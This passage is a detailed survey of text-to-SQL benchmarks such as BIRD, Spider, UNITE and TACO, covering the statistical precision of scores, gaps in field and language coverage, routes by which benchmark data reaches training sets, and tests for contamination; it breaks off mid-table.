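BIRD's development set has 1,534 questions on 11 databases. Mandal and colleagues and *DFIN-SQL* give 1,533, but Li and colleagues confirm the higher number, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) breaks it down into 860 simple, 443 moderate and 231 challenging questions. For a system with 70% accuracy and an assumed *r* of 0.02, the calculation is:

1. There are 1,534 / 11 = 139.5 questions per database on average.
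2. The design effect is 1 + 138.5 × 0.02 = 3.77.
3. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,534) = 0.0117, or about 1.2 percentage points.
4. Multiplying by √3.77 = 1.94 gives about 2.3 points.

The 1,534 questions then give about as much precision as 407 independent ones. A 95% confidence interval widens from 68–72% to roughly 65.5–74.5%.

The value of 0.02 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. At 70% accuracy, it means that a system's true accuracy varies between databases with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. An *r* of 0.01 corresponds to 4.6 points and 0.05 to about 10. The next table shows the standard error for these values, in percentage points, again at 70% accuracy:

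| Correlation *r* | BIRD: 1,534 questions, 11 databases | Spider: 1,034 questions, 20 databases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Spider's development set has a third fewer questions than BIRD's, but they cover more databases, so its score is more precise if results within a database are even slightly correlated. Writing more questions for BIRD's 11 databases would therefore help little. With an *r* of 0.02, doubling the number of questions would lower the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.1 points, and no number of questions could bring it below about 2.0. Spreading the existing 1,534 questions over 22 databases would lower it to 1.8.

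The formula assumes that every database has the same number of questions. Mandal and colleagues report that the number ranges from 4 to 120 in Spider's development set. Uneven numbers increase the error further because a few large databases then determine much of the average. Many of Spider's questions are also paraphrases of one another and share a reference query, which makes their outcomes even more alike.

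A more basic objection is that the calculation treats the databases as a random sample from a larger population, when Li and colleagues took what they could find on public platforms. The true uncertainty about databases elsewhere is therefore probably larger than any of these figures. But someone who only wants to know how a system performs on these 11 databases can ignore the design effect.

The correction also matters less when two systems answer the same questions. A hard database lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Venkat and Anjali provide some evidence for this. They had GPT-5.1 answer both development sets and compared an old and a new confidence score by how reliably each ranked right answers above wrong ones. They then calculated the margin of error twice, first by resampling single answers and then by resampling whole databases:

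| Test | Improvement | 95% interval, resampling answers | 95% interval, resampling databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.106 | 0.077 to 0.134 | 0.073 to 0.144 |
| BIRD, second run | 0.165 | 0.129 to 0.204 | 0.133 to 0.197 |
| Spider | 0.159 | 0.097 to 0.221 | 0.098 to 0.234 |

Resampling databases widened the interval in two cases and narrowed it in the third. Venkat and Anjali caution that these intervals are approximate because there are so few databases. Their measure is a ranking score, so the result may not hold exactly for differences in accuracy.

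When a suite has only one database for a field, differences between databases cannot average out. Suppose a system answers 70% of 139 questions correctly on the only medical database in a suite. With an *r* of 0.02, the standard error is about 7.5 points when this figure is used to estimate accuracy on medical databases in general. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 85%, which is too wide to tell whether the system is better or worse at medicine than at other fields.

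### Suites that stay within one field

Some benchmarks cover one field in depth. EHRSQL uses electronic health records, and Li and colleagues say that it and similar datasets have large databases and more professional queries than general suites do. ScienceBenchmark covers scientific databases in depth. Ten of the eighteen datasets in *UNITE* cover a single field, and nine of those have one database.

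Lan and colleagues tested the same models on all eighteen, so scores in one field can be compared with scores on Spider. The table below gives the execution accuracy of two models. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, received no examples. PICARD, a smaller system that discards invalid SQL as it generates a query, had been trained on Spider.

| Dataset | Field | Test questions | Tables per database | Codex | PICARD |
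|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development set | Mixed | 1,034 | 5.3 | 73.4% | 79.4% |
| ParaphraseBench | Medicine | 342 | 1 | 88.3% | 81.6% |
| Criteria2SQL | Healthcare | 303 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| SEOSS-Queries | Software | 1,162 | 13 | 64.5% | 49.3% |
| GeoQuery | Geography | 532 | 7 | 56.4% | 48.1% |
| Advising | Education | 378 | 15 | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| ATIS | Flights | 289 | 25 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
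| FIBEN | Finance | 275 | 152 | 0% | 11.5% |

Most scores are far below those on Spider, and Lan and colleagues conclude that Spider is a poor proxy for real applications. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

The two health datasets are at opposite ends of the range. ParaphraseBench has one table with eight columns, and its 342 questions correspond to 56 distinct queries. Criteria2SQL converts the entry criteria of medical studies into queries of a fixed form, which return patient IDs from a single table. RASAT, another system in the comparison, also scored 0% on Criteria2SQL after training on Spider. It reached 77.9% after training on the merged datasets, which include 1,400 Criteria2SQL examples. The 0% score therefore probably comes more from the unfamiliar format than from a lack of medical knowledge.

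Datasets also differ in how often their questions mention the columns and values that the reference query uses. In Spider, the questions mention about half of the columns and 96% of the values. In the finance dataset FIBEN, whose questions come from business intelligence experts, they mention 0.1% of the columns and 8.5% of the values. FIBEN's low scores could be due to this wording, to its 152 tables, or to its financial content. These causes can't be separated with only one database per field.

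Finance also shows that a field's name is a poor guide to how its databases are structured. BIRD's Czech bank database has eight tables, each with at most 16 columns. FIBEN's 152 tables average 2.5 columns. Bank-Financials, a dataset that *CodeS* (2024) introduced, has four tables, one of them with 65 columns. A system that handles many small tables well may still choose the wrong column from 65 similar ones. Bank-Financials also has only 91 test questions, so a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 4.8 points even as an estimate of accuracy on that one database.

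A single-field suite is therefore most useful to people whose data resemble it. A hospital with similar records can learn more from EHRSQL than from a general average, because the questions and tables are closer to its own. To support claims about healthcare as a whole, a suite would need many health databases from different institutions. More questions about the same records would not be enough, just as more questions on BIRD's 11 databases would add little.

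### UNITE and TACO

Merging existing datasets is an easy way to widen coverage. *UNITE*, which was built this way, has about 97,000 training and 27,000 test questions, and roughly three times as many query patterns as Spider. Lan and colleagues converted the merged datasets to one format and kept the training and test databases separate. They used single-database datasets only for testing.

About 91% of the 29,000 databases are single tables from WikiSQL, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. Five of the eighteen datasets are Spider and four derivatives that reword its questions or turn them into dialogues. WikiSQL supplies 58% of the test questions. Lan and colleagues keep it from dominating by averaging over datasets instead of questions, so 107 questions about films count as much as WikiSQL's 15,878. But the result then depends largely on which datasets are included. For example,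 adding another Spider variant would raise the average without covering a new subject area.

Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, started from the data that governments hold. One part of the benchmark, SmartCity, has 1,500 real questions that residents of Beijing put to a city service online, by telephone or in person. The other, OpenData, has 13,000 artificial questions on published data from Beijing and the United States:

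| Part of TACO | Questions | Databases | Tables | Tables per database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartCity | 1,500 real | 31 | 117 | 3.8 |
| Beijing open data | 7,000 artificial | 28 | 3,010 | 107.5 |
| US open data | 6,000 artificial | 24 | 9,994 | 416.4 |

SmartCity's data come from 31 government departments and cover transport, healthcare, finance and other public business, so its domains follow the way a city organises its work rather than a researcher's labels. The task is also harder than in Spider or BIRD, because the system must work out for itself which database to use. In one example, a resident complains that a car repair shop is polluting and seems to have no licence, and asks for a check of the emissions data. The answer requires the environmental bureau's measurements and another department's business register.

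People did all the annotation for SmartCity. A coordinator split complicated requests into simpler ones, subject experts wrote the SQL, and a separate team ran and checked it. The final set includes only questions the data could answer, so it leaves out some of what residents ask. Researchers must apply for access or submit their models to the team, which protects privacy and makes it harder for the questions to leak into training data.

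The artificial questions are less realistic. Deng and colleagues took the structure of real queries, filled it with tables from the open data portals, and had a language model write matching questions. The American part therefore pairs American tables with questions that nobody in the United States asked. Deng and colleagues report that the best system they tested still performs well below human experts. Their test combines several difficulties, including vague requests and finding the right tables, so the result does not show that government data are harder to query than other data.

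### Missing fields, languages and private data

General suites are weakest on data that machines record continuously. In *TQTS-BENCH*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared existing benchmarks across 22 fields and found that those for relational databases concentrate on general subjects such as finance, healthcare and education, and rarely cover connected devices or cloud services. Their own benchmark covers all 22 fields, but they also chose the fields. It uses databases designed for time series, such as sensor readings, and most of these databases have their own query languages. Claude Opus 5 answered 48.98% of the questions correctly, while people correctly answered 87.34% of a random tenth of them.

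The subject matter accounts for only part of that gap. Lyu and colleagues took questions that a model had failed, moved the data into ordinary relational databases and asked for standard SQL. The model then got 32.21% right, so nearly a third of those failures had more to do with the query language than with the subject matter.

Coverage of human languages is also narrow. Spider, BIRD and *UNITE* are in English. CSpider translates Spider into Chinese, according to *A Survey of Large Language Model-Based Generative AI for Text-to-SQL* (2024), so it covers the same subjects in another language. TACO has questions in Chinese and English, and its Beijing data are new. A company whose staff ask questions in Portuguese or Arabic can learn little from these benchmarks about how well a system will understand those questions.

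Spider and BIRD also contain no private business data and lack the very large schemas of many companies, which can have more than a thousand columns. Private databases often depend on conventions that only the staff know. In a constructed example from Venkat and Anjali, an organisation wants to know how many of its sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query filters on the location column and returns 2, but the correct answer is 213, because the staff stopped filling in that column years ago and now record the state in the first characters of the site's code. The schema doesn't show this change. Public databases can have such conventions too, but their documentation has to explain them to outsiders before anyone can write a fair question about them.

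## How benchmark material reaches a model's training data

Much of the data behind Spider and BIRD is on the web, along with many of their questions and reference queries, so a language model may have been trained on this material before anyone tests it. Companies' private tables, by contrast, are rarely online. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and program code. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set chosen for a task, such as pairs of questions and SQL queries. Benchmark material can enter at either stage, and its effect on a score depends on which part of the benchmark was in the training data.

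### Four kinds of overlap

| What the model has seen | Example | What it can inflate |
|---|---|---|
| A question with its reference query | Spider's question about the home countries of singers over 20, with its query | The score on that question |
| The schema, or a dump of the database | The commands that create BIRD's tables on California schools | Schema linking and joins in every question on that database |
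| The public data behind the database | Formula 1 results | The choice of names and codes to search for |
| A recurring query pattern | Counting all the rows of a table | The score on common questions about any database |

Memorising answers gives a model the most direct advantage. For the question about singers, Spider stores `SELECT DISTINCT Country FROM singer WHERE Age > 20`, and a model that has memorised this query can return it without interpreting the question. If a reference query is wrong, such a model would even outscore a careful analyst, because execution accuracy measures agreement with the stored answer.

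A dump is a file of commands that rebuilds a database, including its tables, keys and some or all of its rows. A model that knows it has less to work out about which columns to use and how to join them. *SQL-Exchange* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with a schema can help. It fine-tuned two small models on about 1,300 queries from BIRD's training databases, and separately on versions of those queries rewritten for the database under test:

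| Model and test database | No fine-tuning | Queries on training databases | Queries rewritten for the test database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, California schools | 6.74% | 5.62% | 14.61% |
| Mistral-7B, toxicology | 8.28% | 10.34% | 22.07% |
| CodeLlama-7B, California schools | 3.37% | 1.12% | 7.87% |
| CodeLlama-7B, toxicology | 8.97% | 15.17% | 20.00% |

The rewritten queries did better in all four cases. Converted from percentages to counts, the advantage ranges from 6 to 17 questions, out of 89 on schools and 145 on toxicology. Both models are very weak, and they were trained to write queries on the schema, which probably teaches them more than training on a dump would.

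Knowledge of the public data is less useful, because the model has to return a query instead of a fact. It can still help with stored values, for example if the model knows that Lewis Hamilton's driver code is `HAM`. A model could also write a memorized answer into the query. `SELECT 'Lewis Hamilton'` is valid SQL, and it counts as correct under execution accuracy whenever that name is the right result. Test-suite accuracy would usually catch this, because it runs the query on generated databases with different contents.

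Zhao, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2024), in *Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models*, measured what models know about BIRD's data. They deleted columns from the databases on football, Formula 1, California schools and superheroes, had models fill in the missing values, and ran hand-written queries on the completed tables. GPT-4 Turbo, with five example rows in its prompt, scored 48.2% for the accuracy of the values it filled in and answered 40.0% of 120 questions correctly. It could infer some values without remembering them, since a school's web address often resembles its name, but newer models probably remember more. Zhao and colleagues left out the Czech bank database because its records were too specific for a general model to know, so any benefit from public data is likely to differ between databases.

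### Public copies

Dataset hosts and code repositories are the most obvious route into pretraining. Anyone can download Spider's training and development questions from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Later projects make further copies. Zhao and colleagues took their 120 questions from BIRD's development databases and released them on the code-sharing site GitHub with BIRD's reference queries. A developer who removed BIRD's own files from a training collection could therefore leave some of its answers in. Some of Spider's variants are harder to detect because they replace words in the questions with synonyms or remove the column names, so a search for the original wording would miss them.

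Research papers also print benchmark questions. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows the question about singers and one about school openings in Alameda County, both with SQL. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) prints a question about how much a bank client paid in 1998, with its query. Such examples are few compared with BIRD's 1,534 development questions, and some could mislead a model, such as the wrong query that Jivani and colleagues print, written by a model for a question about free school meals in Los Angeles.

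Kaggle and tutorials both contain copies of the source databases. Analysis code shared by Kaggle users may contain column names and common calculations but no benchmark questions, while a tutorial may solve an exercise much like one in Spider.

None of this proves that a particular model has trained on a particular copy. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) says only that OpenAI's models may have trained on Spider, because little is known about where their training data comes from. Researchers outside the company have to look for signs in a model's answers that it has seen the benchmark.

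### Synthetic training sets

Human annotation is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the questions and queries for fine-tuning. Some of these sets don't use a benchmark's databases. *Beyond Static Pipelines* (2026) describes SynSQL-2.5M as having 2,544,390 question-query pairs on 16,583 databases that language models made from web tables. Other sets are made for particular benchmarks. *DB-Explore* (2025) generated 21,273 pairs for BIRD and 16,457 for Spider, and *SemanticAgent* (2026) generated 30,000 for BIRD and 40,000 for Spider.

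*SemanticAgent* generates question-query pairs from schemas and sampled values, without using the benchmarks' own questions or queries. It also discards any pair whose wording is too close to a public evaluation question or query, which removed 764 pairs, or 0.76%. This filter does not detect shared schemas, so a generated question about a test database stays in if it is phrased in a new way.

Training on a benchmark's own tables matters most when the benchmark has very few databases. *SemanticAgent* made 5,000 training pairs for EHRSQL, a health-records benchmark with only two databases. Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on EHRSQL from 24.3% to 36.8%. Some of that gain probably comes from training on the same tables used in the test. The comparison with rival methods is fairer because *SemanticAgent* trained the models for those methods on data from the same sources.

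*RingSQL* (Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues, 2026) shows how a synthetic dataset can preserve a benchmark's split. The team filled 32 hand-designed templates and generators with names and values from Spider's training and development databases, then had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the questions. Of the 5,000 resulting pairs, 4,000 come from training databases and 1,000 from development databases. Spider's development schemas stay unseen only if a developer trains on just the 4,000. The paper refers at one point to training on the set's 5,000 examples, which, taken literally, would include both groups.

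One way to limit the problem is to generate training data from one benchmark and test on another. *EvolSQL* (2026) generated its data using only BIRD's schemas and example queries, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% on BIRD and 86.1% on Spider's test set. The model can't have learned Spider's schemas from the synthetic data, so the Spider score is better evidence of general skill, although pretraining may still have exposed the model to Spider.

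### Legitimate training and leakage

Whether a kind of training is fair depends on what the score is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show how well a system handles databases it has not seen, the routes sort as follows:

| Training material | Status |
|---|---|
| The suite's own training part | Legitimate, since the organisers publish it for this purpose |
| New questions on the training databases | Legitimate |
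| Web pages with the public data behind a database | Ordinary general knowledge, though it can make public databases easier than private ones |
| New questions on the development or test databases | Leakage of the schema, even if no question matches |
| Development or test questions with their reference queries | Leakage, whether deliberate or accidental |

In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) use benchmark material only in legitimate ways. They compared BIRD's training queries with those in SynSQL-2.5M to find query structures that BIRD lacked, then had a language model write new examples that used these structures on BIRD's training databases. Their model reached 64.9% on the development set after training on about 12,600 different examples.

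Writing questions about the test database is fair when the aim is to measure how well a system adapts to a known database, as with KaggleDBQA's training examples. *SQL-Exchange* measures the same thing. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as performance on an unfamiliar database.

BIRD's training and development sets use entirely different databases, so Jivani and colleagues argue that training on the first gives no unfair advantage on the second. But the two sets also share annotators, hints and habits of writing SQL. Sterbentz and colleagues found that models trained on BIRD did better on its development set than models trained on most synthetic sets, and that models trained on Spider did best on Spider and its variants. Averaged over six benchmarks, however, models trained on *RingSQL*'s synthetic data scored higher, at 69.80% against 68.51% for BIRD and 68.45% for Spider.

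Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, identified some of the habits that models pick up from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on BIRD, two models used `COUNT(*)` less often and counted a named column more often, as BIRD's training queries do. They also began to return one overall total where a question asked for a total per customer. These changes appeared on questions from another dataset that the models had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set is legitimate, but part of the gain may therefore be of no use elsewhere.

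### What a cross-domain split prevents

Ashsinha1, in *Integrity audit*, an undated post on Hugging Face, reports a check for duplicates in Spider. The check compared 7,000 training questions with the 1,034 development questions:

| Shared between training and development | Number | Share of development set |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 0 | 0% |
| Identical questions | 6 | 0.58% |
| Identical reference queries | 8 | 0.77% |
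| Question and query both identical | 2 | 0.19% |

Each of the six questions is asked of different data. For instance, "What is the total number of airlines?" appears with two flight databases that both have a table called `AIRLINES`. A model could answer it by remembering the training set, because the same row-counting query works on both databases, but it would learn little from doing so.

The check also shows that searching for duplicates by wording alone can overcount them. In the training split, a comparison of wording flagged 77 groups of similar questions, but only 8 were real duplicates. In the rest, similar questions referred to different databases or required different queries. For example, "How many players are there?" is asked about both tennis and a riding club.

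The 7,000 questions were written for Spider itself and exclude the 1,659 that *PSM-SQL* (2025) lists as coming from older datasets. For these 7,000, the check confirms that Spider's split keeps the development databases out of the training part.

*Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) goes further and says that the separate databases ensure a test of generalisation "rather than memorization". That was a reasonable conclusion in 2018, when researchers trained their models mainly on Spider's training part. Modern models are pretrained on a large part of the web, where both the training and development parts are available. The split controls what developers add in fine-tuning but has no effect on the pretraining data. The duplicate check has the same limit because it compares two parts of Spider with each other, not with a model's training data.

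### New benchmarks made from old data

If a model's training data ends before a benchmark comes out, the model can't have seen the finished question and query pairs, though it may have seen the databases. BIRD appeared in 2023, but its Czech loan records had been public since 1999. Ranaldi and colleagues raise this problem with both BIRD and Spider, arguing that a benchmark built from Kaggle or Wikipedia is not as new as its publication date suggests.

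They add that a hidden test set may have the same fault, and that BIRD's does to the extent that its new schemas hold public data. A score on such a test set is good evidence that the system has not memorised the queries, but weaker evidence of how it would handle databases whose contents were never public.

A hidden test set can also become public. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, analysed 11,245 queries on 196 Spider databases. Spider's training and development sets combined have only 9,693 questions on 166 databases, so the sample must include much of the test set. A model trained after the test set's release could have seen those answers too, which makes Spider test scores from different years hard to compare.

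### How few patterns cover most queries

A query pattern is what remains of a query when its particular names and values are removed. The query about customers in Porto has this pattern:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT [name])
FROM [name] JOIN [name] ON [name] = [name]
WHERE [name] = [text] AND [name] > [number]
```

The same query pattern could count the Spanish airlines that fly a plane with more than 200 seats. A model that learned the pattern in training still has to find the right tables, columns and values, but it can reuse the form of the query.

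Li, Mimno and Jo reduced 20,489 queries on 376 databases to patterns of this kind and found 4,587 different ones. A few are extremely common:

| Share of queries covered | Patterns needed | Share of all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.15% |
| 30% | 42 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 140 | 3.1% |
| 70% | 605 | 13.2% |
| 90% | 2,565 | 55.9% |
| 100% | 4,587 | 100% |

The two most common query patterns are selecting one column where another equals a given text and counting all the rows in a table. The last 10% of queries, about 2,049, need 2,022 further patterns, or almost one each. Li, Mimno and Jo conclude that templates could handle much of the work now done by language models, at lower cost and with less risk.

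Their sample probably overstates the repetition. Spider supplies 55% of the queries, and its creators deliberately reused query patterns and paraphrased questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote another 2,112 queries, about a tenth of the total, which may reflect that model's habits.

Jivani and colleagues show that Spider and BIRD differ greatly in how many of their questions share a query pattern. Their stricter definition of a pattern removes only the values from a query, so matching queries must use the same tables and columns. By this definition, 966 of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set (93%) share a pattern with another question, compared with 134 of 1,534 (9%) in BIRD's. Spider's 966 questions fall into 482 patterns, almost exactly two each, as one would expect from paraphrased pairs. If a researcher takes a prompt's example queries from Spider's development set, the examples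 can therefore include one with the same structure as the correct query for nearly every question.

Patterns also recur across the training and development sets of a suite. After removing names and values, Rafiei and colleagues found that 32% of the distinct patterns in BIRD's development set also occur in its training set. Only 2% occur in Gretel, a synthetic dataset with 100,000 training examples, more than ten times as many as BIRD has. The amount of training data matters less here than whether it comes from the same suite. The share of development questions whose pattern occurs in BIRD's training set is probably higher than 32%, because common patterns are the most likely to appear in both sets.

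Cai and colleagues tested whether such coverage affects accuracy. They trained one model on 3,000 random examples from BIRD's training set and another on 3,000 without sums, counts or averages. The second model did worse overall, especially on questions that need those calculations.

This overlap is not contamination in itself, because knowing common patterns is part of knowing SQL. Real users also repeat themselves. Jivani and colleagues examined the questions that executives at a large bank had sent to its database staff, and estimated that more than half would need a query that differed from an earlier one only in its values. BIRD's development set has less repetition than the bank's questions, so a system that reuses past queries could be more useful there than its BIRD score suggests.

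## Tests for whether a model has seen the benchmark

Outside researchers have to look for signs of contamination in a model's answers. A model trained on a benchmark may produce column names that weren't in its prompt, do better on the benchmark's questions than on equally hard new ones, or fail on reworded questions. Each of these signs can have other causes, so a test needs a good comparison to be convincing.

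### A new dataset to compare with Spider

A high score on Spider could come from skill or from familiarity. To tell them apart, Ranaldi and colleagues built Termite, a dataset that GPT-3.5 could not have seen, and gave the model the same tasks on both. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of interest for its method. The team wrote Termite's ten databases by hand instead of taking them from public sources, and encrypted the files to keep them out of later training data. They also matched Termite to Spider's development set:

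| | Spider development set | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Questions | 1,034 | 202 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Foreign keys per 100 columns | 16 | 13 |
| Column names made of several words | 63% | 51% |
| Abbreviated column names | 10% | 12% |

Both sets use Spider's four difficulty levels, which depend on the reference query. An easy query uses one table. A medium query has one join or one calculation such as a count, a hard query combines several of these, and an extra-hard query may contain another query. Termite has about five questions per level for each database.

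Similar tables do not guarantee equally hard questions, so Ranaldi and colleagues also asked ten people who knew SQL to pick the correct query from three options for 20 random questions from each set. On average, they chose correctly 91% of the time on Spider and 94% on Termite, and the team concluded that the two sets are equally hard. But recognising a correct query is easier than writing one, and with scores this close to 100%, a real difference in difficulty would be hard to detect.

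### Guessing hidden column names

Ranaldi and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5 could reproduce Spider's schemas. They took the commands that create each database, removed the sample rows, hid a quarter of the column names in every table, and asked the model to fill in the hidden names, counting only exact matches as correct.

Some hidden column names are much better evidence than others that a model has seen the benchmark. Spider's table of singers has a column called `Is_male`. Someone guessing would more likely write `gender` or `sex`, so a model that writes `Is_male` has probably seen the table before. A model could easily guess a hidden `Name` next to `Singer_ID` without having seen the table.

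GPT-3.5 filled in 33.4% of the hidden names on Spider and 13.2% on Termite, averaged over databases. The results varied widely within each set, with standard deviations of 33.0 points between Spider's databases and 18.7 between Termite's. The standard error of the difference is therefore

```
SE  = √( 33.0² / 20 + 18.7² / 10 ) = 9.5 points
gap = 33.4 − 13.2 = 20.2 points, or about 2.1 × SE
```

If GPT-3.5 could guess both sets equally well, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in 25, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of a difference.

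Much of the gap comes from two Spider databases on which the model guessed every hidden name correctly. One, about high-school students' friendships and likes, has seven columns, and the other, about votes for contestants, has nine. Hiding a quarter of the columns leaves only a few names to guess, and some of them, such as `friend_id` in a table of friendships, are fairly obvious. Without these two databases, Spider's average falls to about 25%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.5 standard errors. Dropping the two best results after seeing them is not quite fair, but it shows how much the gap depends on a handful of names.

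The main rival explanation is that Spider's names are easier to guess. Yu and colleagues had edited them to make them readable. Most of Termite's databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` (pharmacy) and `voli` (flights), and if some column names are Italian too, that alone would have made Termite harder for GPT-3.5. The team's later paper, *Termite Italian Text-to-SQL* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024), presents a version with Italian questions as a test of that language.

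A stronger test would measure how guessable the names are. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) includes such controls for single tables. It compares a language model's answers with those of simple statistical methods, which aren't trained on web text, and also tests the model on altered copies of the data. For Spider, a researcher could ask a language model from before the benchmark's 2018 release to guess the same hidden names.

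Even a clear result would show only that GPT-3.5's training data included the schemas. They could have come from sources other than Spider, since many were public before Spider was released.

### Accuracy on familiar and new databases

Next, Ranaldi and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 wrote better queries for Spider. For each question, the model received the commands that create the database, some sample rows and its own earlier description of the database, but no example queries. They scored the model's queries by test-suite accuracy, using up to 1,000 random databases per schema, and checked by hand the 3% that their software could not run.

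They then repeated the test with less information. They removed the foreign keys, and also the sample rows, because a reader could work out the missing links by matching values. A model that remembered a database should hardly notice the change, while a model seeing it for the first time should do worse. The table gives the average accuracy over databases in both conditions:

| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Spider, keys and rows removed | Termite, keys and rows removed |
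|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% | 91.1% | 62.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 22.7% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

With full information, GPT-3.5 did much better on Spider's easy and hard questions, with both gaps a little over two standard errors. The gap on medium questions is only about 1.2 standard errors, and there is no gap on extra-hard questions. The extra-hard result counts somewhat against the idea that GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider's reference queries, because memorisation should help most with questions the model cannot otherwise answer. The model may still have memorised short queries but not long ones.

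The results after the removal fit the prediction only in part. Accuracy on medium questions fell by 4.5 points on Spider and 3.4 on Termite, the opposite of what Ranaldi and colleagues expected. The largest difference is on easy questions, where accuracy fell by 12 points on Termite and rose by one on Spider. The missing foreign keys cannot explain that loss, because easy queries use a single table and need no join. The missing sample rows might, because they show how values are written in the database. The loss amounts to only about six more wrong answers, spread over four databases.

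Hard questions should be the best test, since they need the most joins. Average accuracy on them fell by 5.7 points on Termite and barely changed on Spider. But accuracy fell in only two Termite databases, to zero in both. It rose from zero to 50% in a third and stayed the same in the other seven. With only a few hard questions per database, the average drop could easily be due to chance.

If knowing a schema raises accuracy, GPT-3.5 should have done better on the Spider databases whose column names it could fill in. The study does not check this, but the published scores can be used to do so. GPT-3.5 guessed none of the hidden names in six databases and at least 40% of them in nine others. Its accuracy on medium questions averages about 79% in both groups, and on easy questions about 89% in the first group and 93% in the second. With so few databases, only a large effect would show up, and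 there is no sign of one.

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated GPT-3.5's Spider scores. Their data suggest that GPT-3.5 probably knew some of Spider's schemas, and show that it did worse on Termite, but do not establish that knowing the schemas explains the gap. They also mention a small pilot in which GPT-4 seemed to be affected too, but give no figures.

### Rewording the questions

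New databases always differ from the old ones in more ways than familiarity. Another test keeps the database and the reference query but rewords the question. A model that understands the question should still answer correctly, but one that partly relies on remembering the original wording might not.

Safarzadeh and colleagues built a test called SPENCE on this idea and applied it to the development sets of Spider, BIRD, SParC and CoSQL. The last two are conversational versions of Spider, in which the user asks a series of related questions about one of Spider's databases. The procedure has five steps:

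1. GPT-5 receives the schema and the reference query and writes ten questions that the query would answer.
2. A parser converts the original question and each rewording into a tree that shows how the words depend on one another.
3. A program counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and ranks the ten rewordings from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (furthest away).
4. A second language model scores how similar each rewording is in meaning to the original, and the team discards those below a cutoff.
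5. The model under test answers the original and the reworded questions, and the team compares its accuracy on each rank with its accuracy on the originals of the same questions.

In the conversational benchmarks, only the user's last question changes.

The number of edits in step 3 is called the tree edit distance. Take the question "How many singers do we have?" and the rewording "How many singers are recorded in the database?" Without the question marks, a parser could represent them like this:

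```
have                    recorded
├─ singers              ├─ singers
│  └─ many              │  └─ many
│     └─ how            │     └─ how
├─ do                   ├─ are
└─ we                   └─ in
                           └─ database
                              └─ the
```

Both trees have the same branch for "how many singers". Turning the first tree into the second takes three replacements ("have" becomes "recorded", "do" becomes "are" and "we" becomes "in") and two additions ("database" and "the"). If each edit counts as one, the distance is five. Replacing only "singers" with "vocalists" in the original question would give a distance of one.

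Safarzadeh and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. For each one, they measured how consistently accuracy fell from rank 1 to rank 10, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of ranks and checks whether the rewording further from the original had the higher or the lower accuracy. Ten ranks make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties,

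```
tau = (pairs where accuracy rises − pairs where accuracy falls) / 45
```

A tau of −1 means that accuracy fell at every step, and 0 means that there was no overall direction. GPT-4o-mini's tau on Spider was −0.91, which corresponds to a fall in 43 of the 45 pairs. On BIRD it was −0.33, or a fall in 30 pairs. The averages over the six models were:

| Benchmark | Released | Mean tau | Mean tau, ranks 3 to 10 only | Models with a 95% interval wholly below zero |
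|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | −0.88 | 6 of 6 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | −0.63 | 6 of 6 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | −0.64 | 6 of 6 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | −0.37 | 1 of 6 |

Tau doesn't measure the size of a fall, since it is −1 whether accuracy drops by a tenth of a point at each rank or by two points. On Spider, accuracy fell from the first rank onward, and by ranks 8 to 10 every model had lost more than ten points. On SParC, it held steady or rose slightly for the first three ranks before falling, and on CoSQL the fall began around rank 6. On BIRD, accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout, and most models did slightly better on the closest rewordings than on the original questions.

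Safarzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models have had more exposure to older benchmarks. They define contamination as a pattern in which scores hold up well under small changes of wording but drop sharply under larger ones. SParC and CoSQL fit that definition better than Spider, where even the smallest changes lowered accuracy.

### Other explanations for the decline

Safarzadeh and colleagues tested several other explanations:

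| Possible cause | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Longer questions | Compared the lengths of rewordings at ranks 1, 5 and 10 | Lengths were similar |
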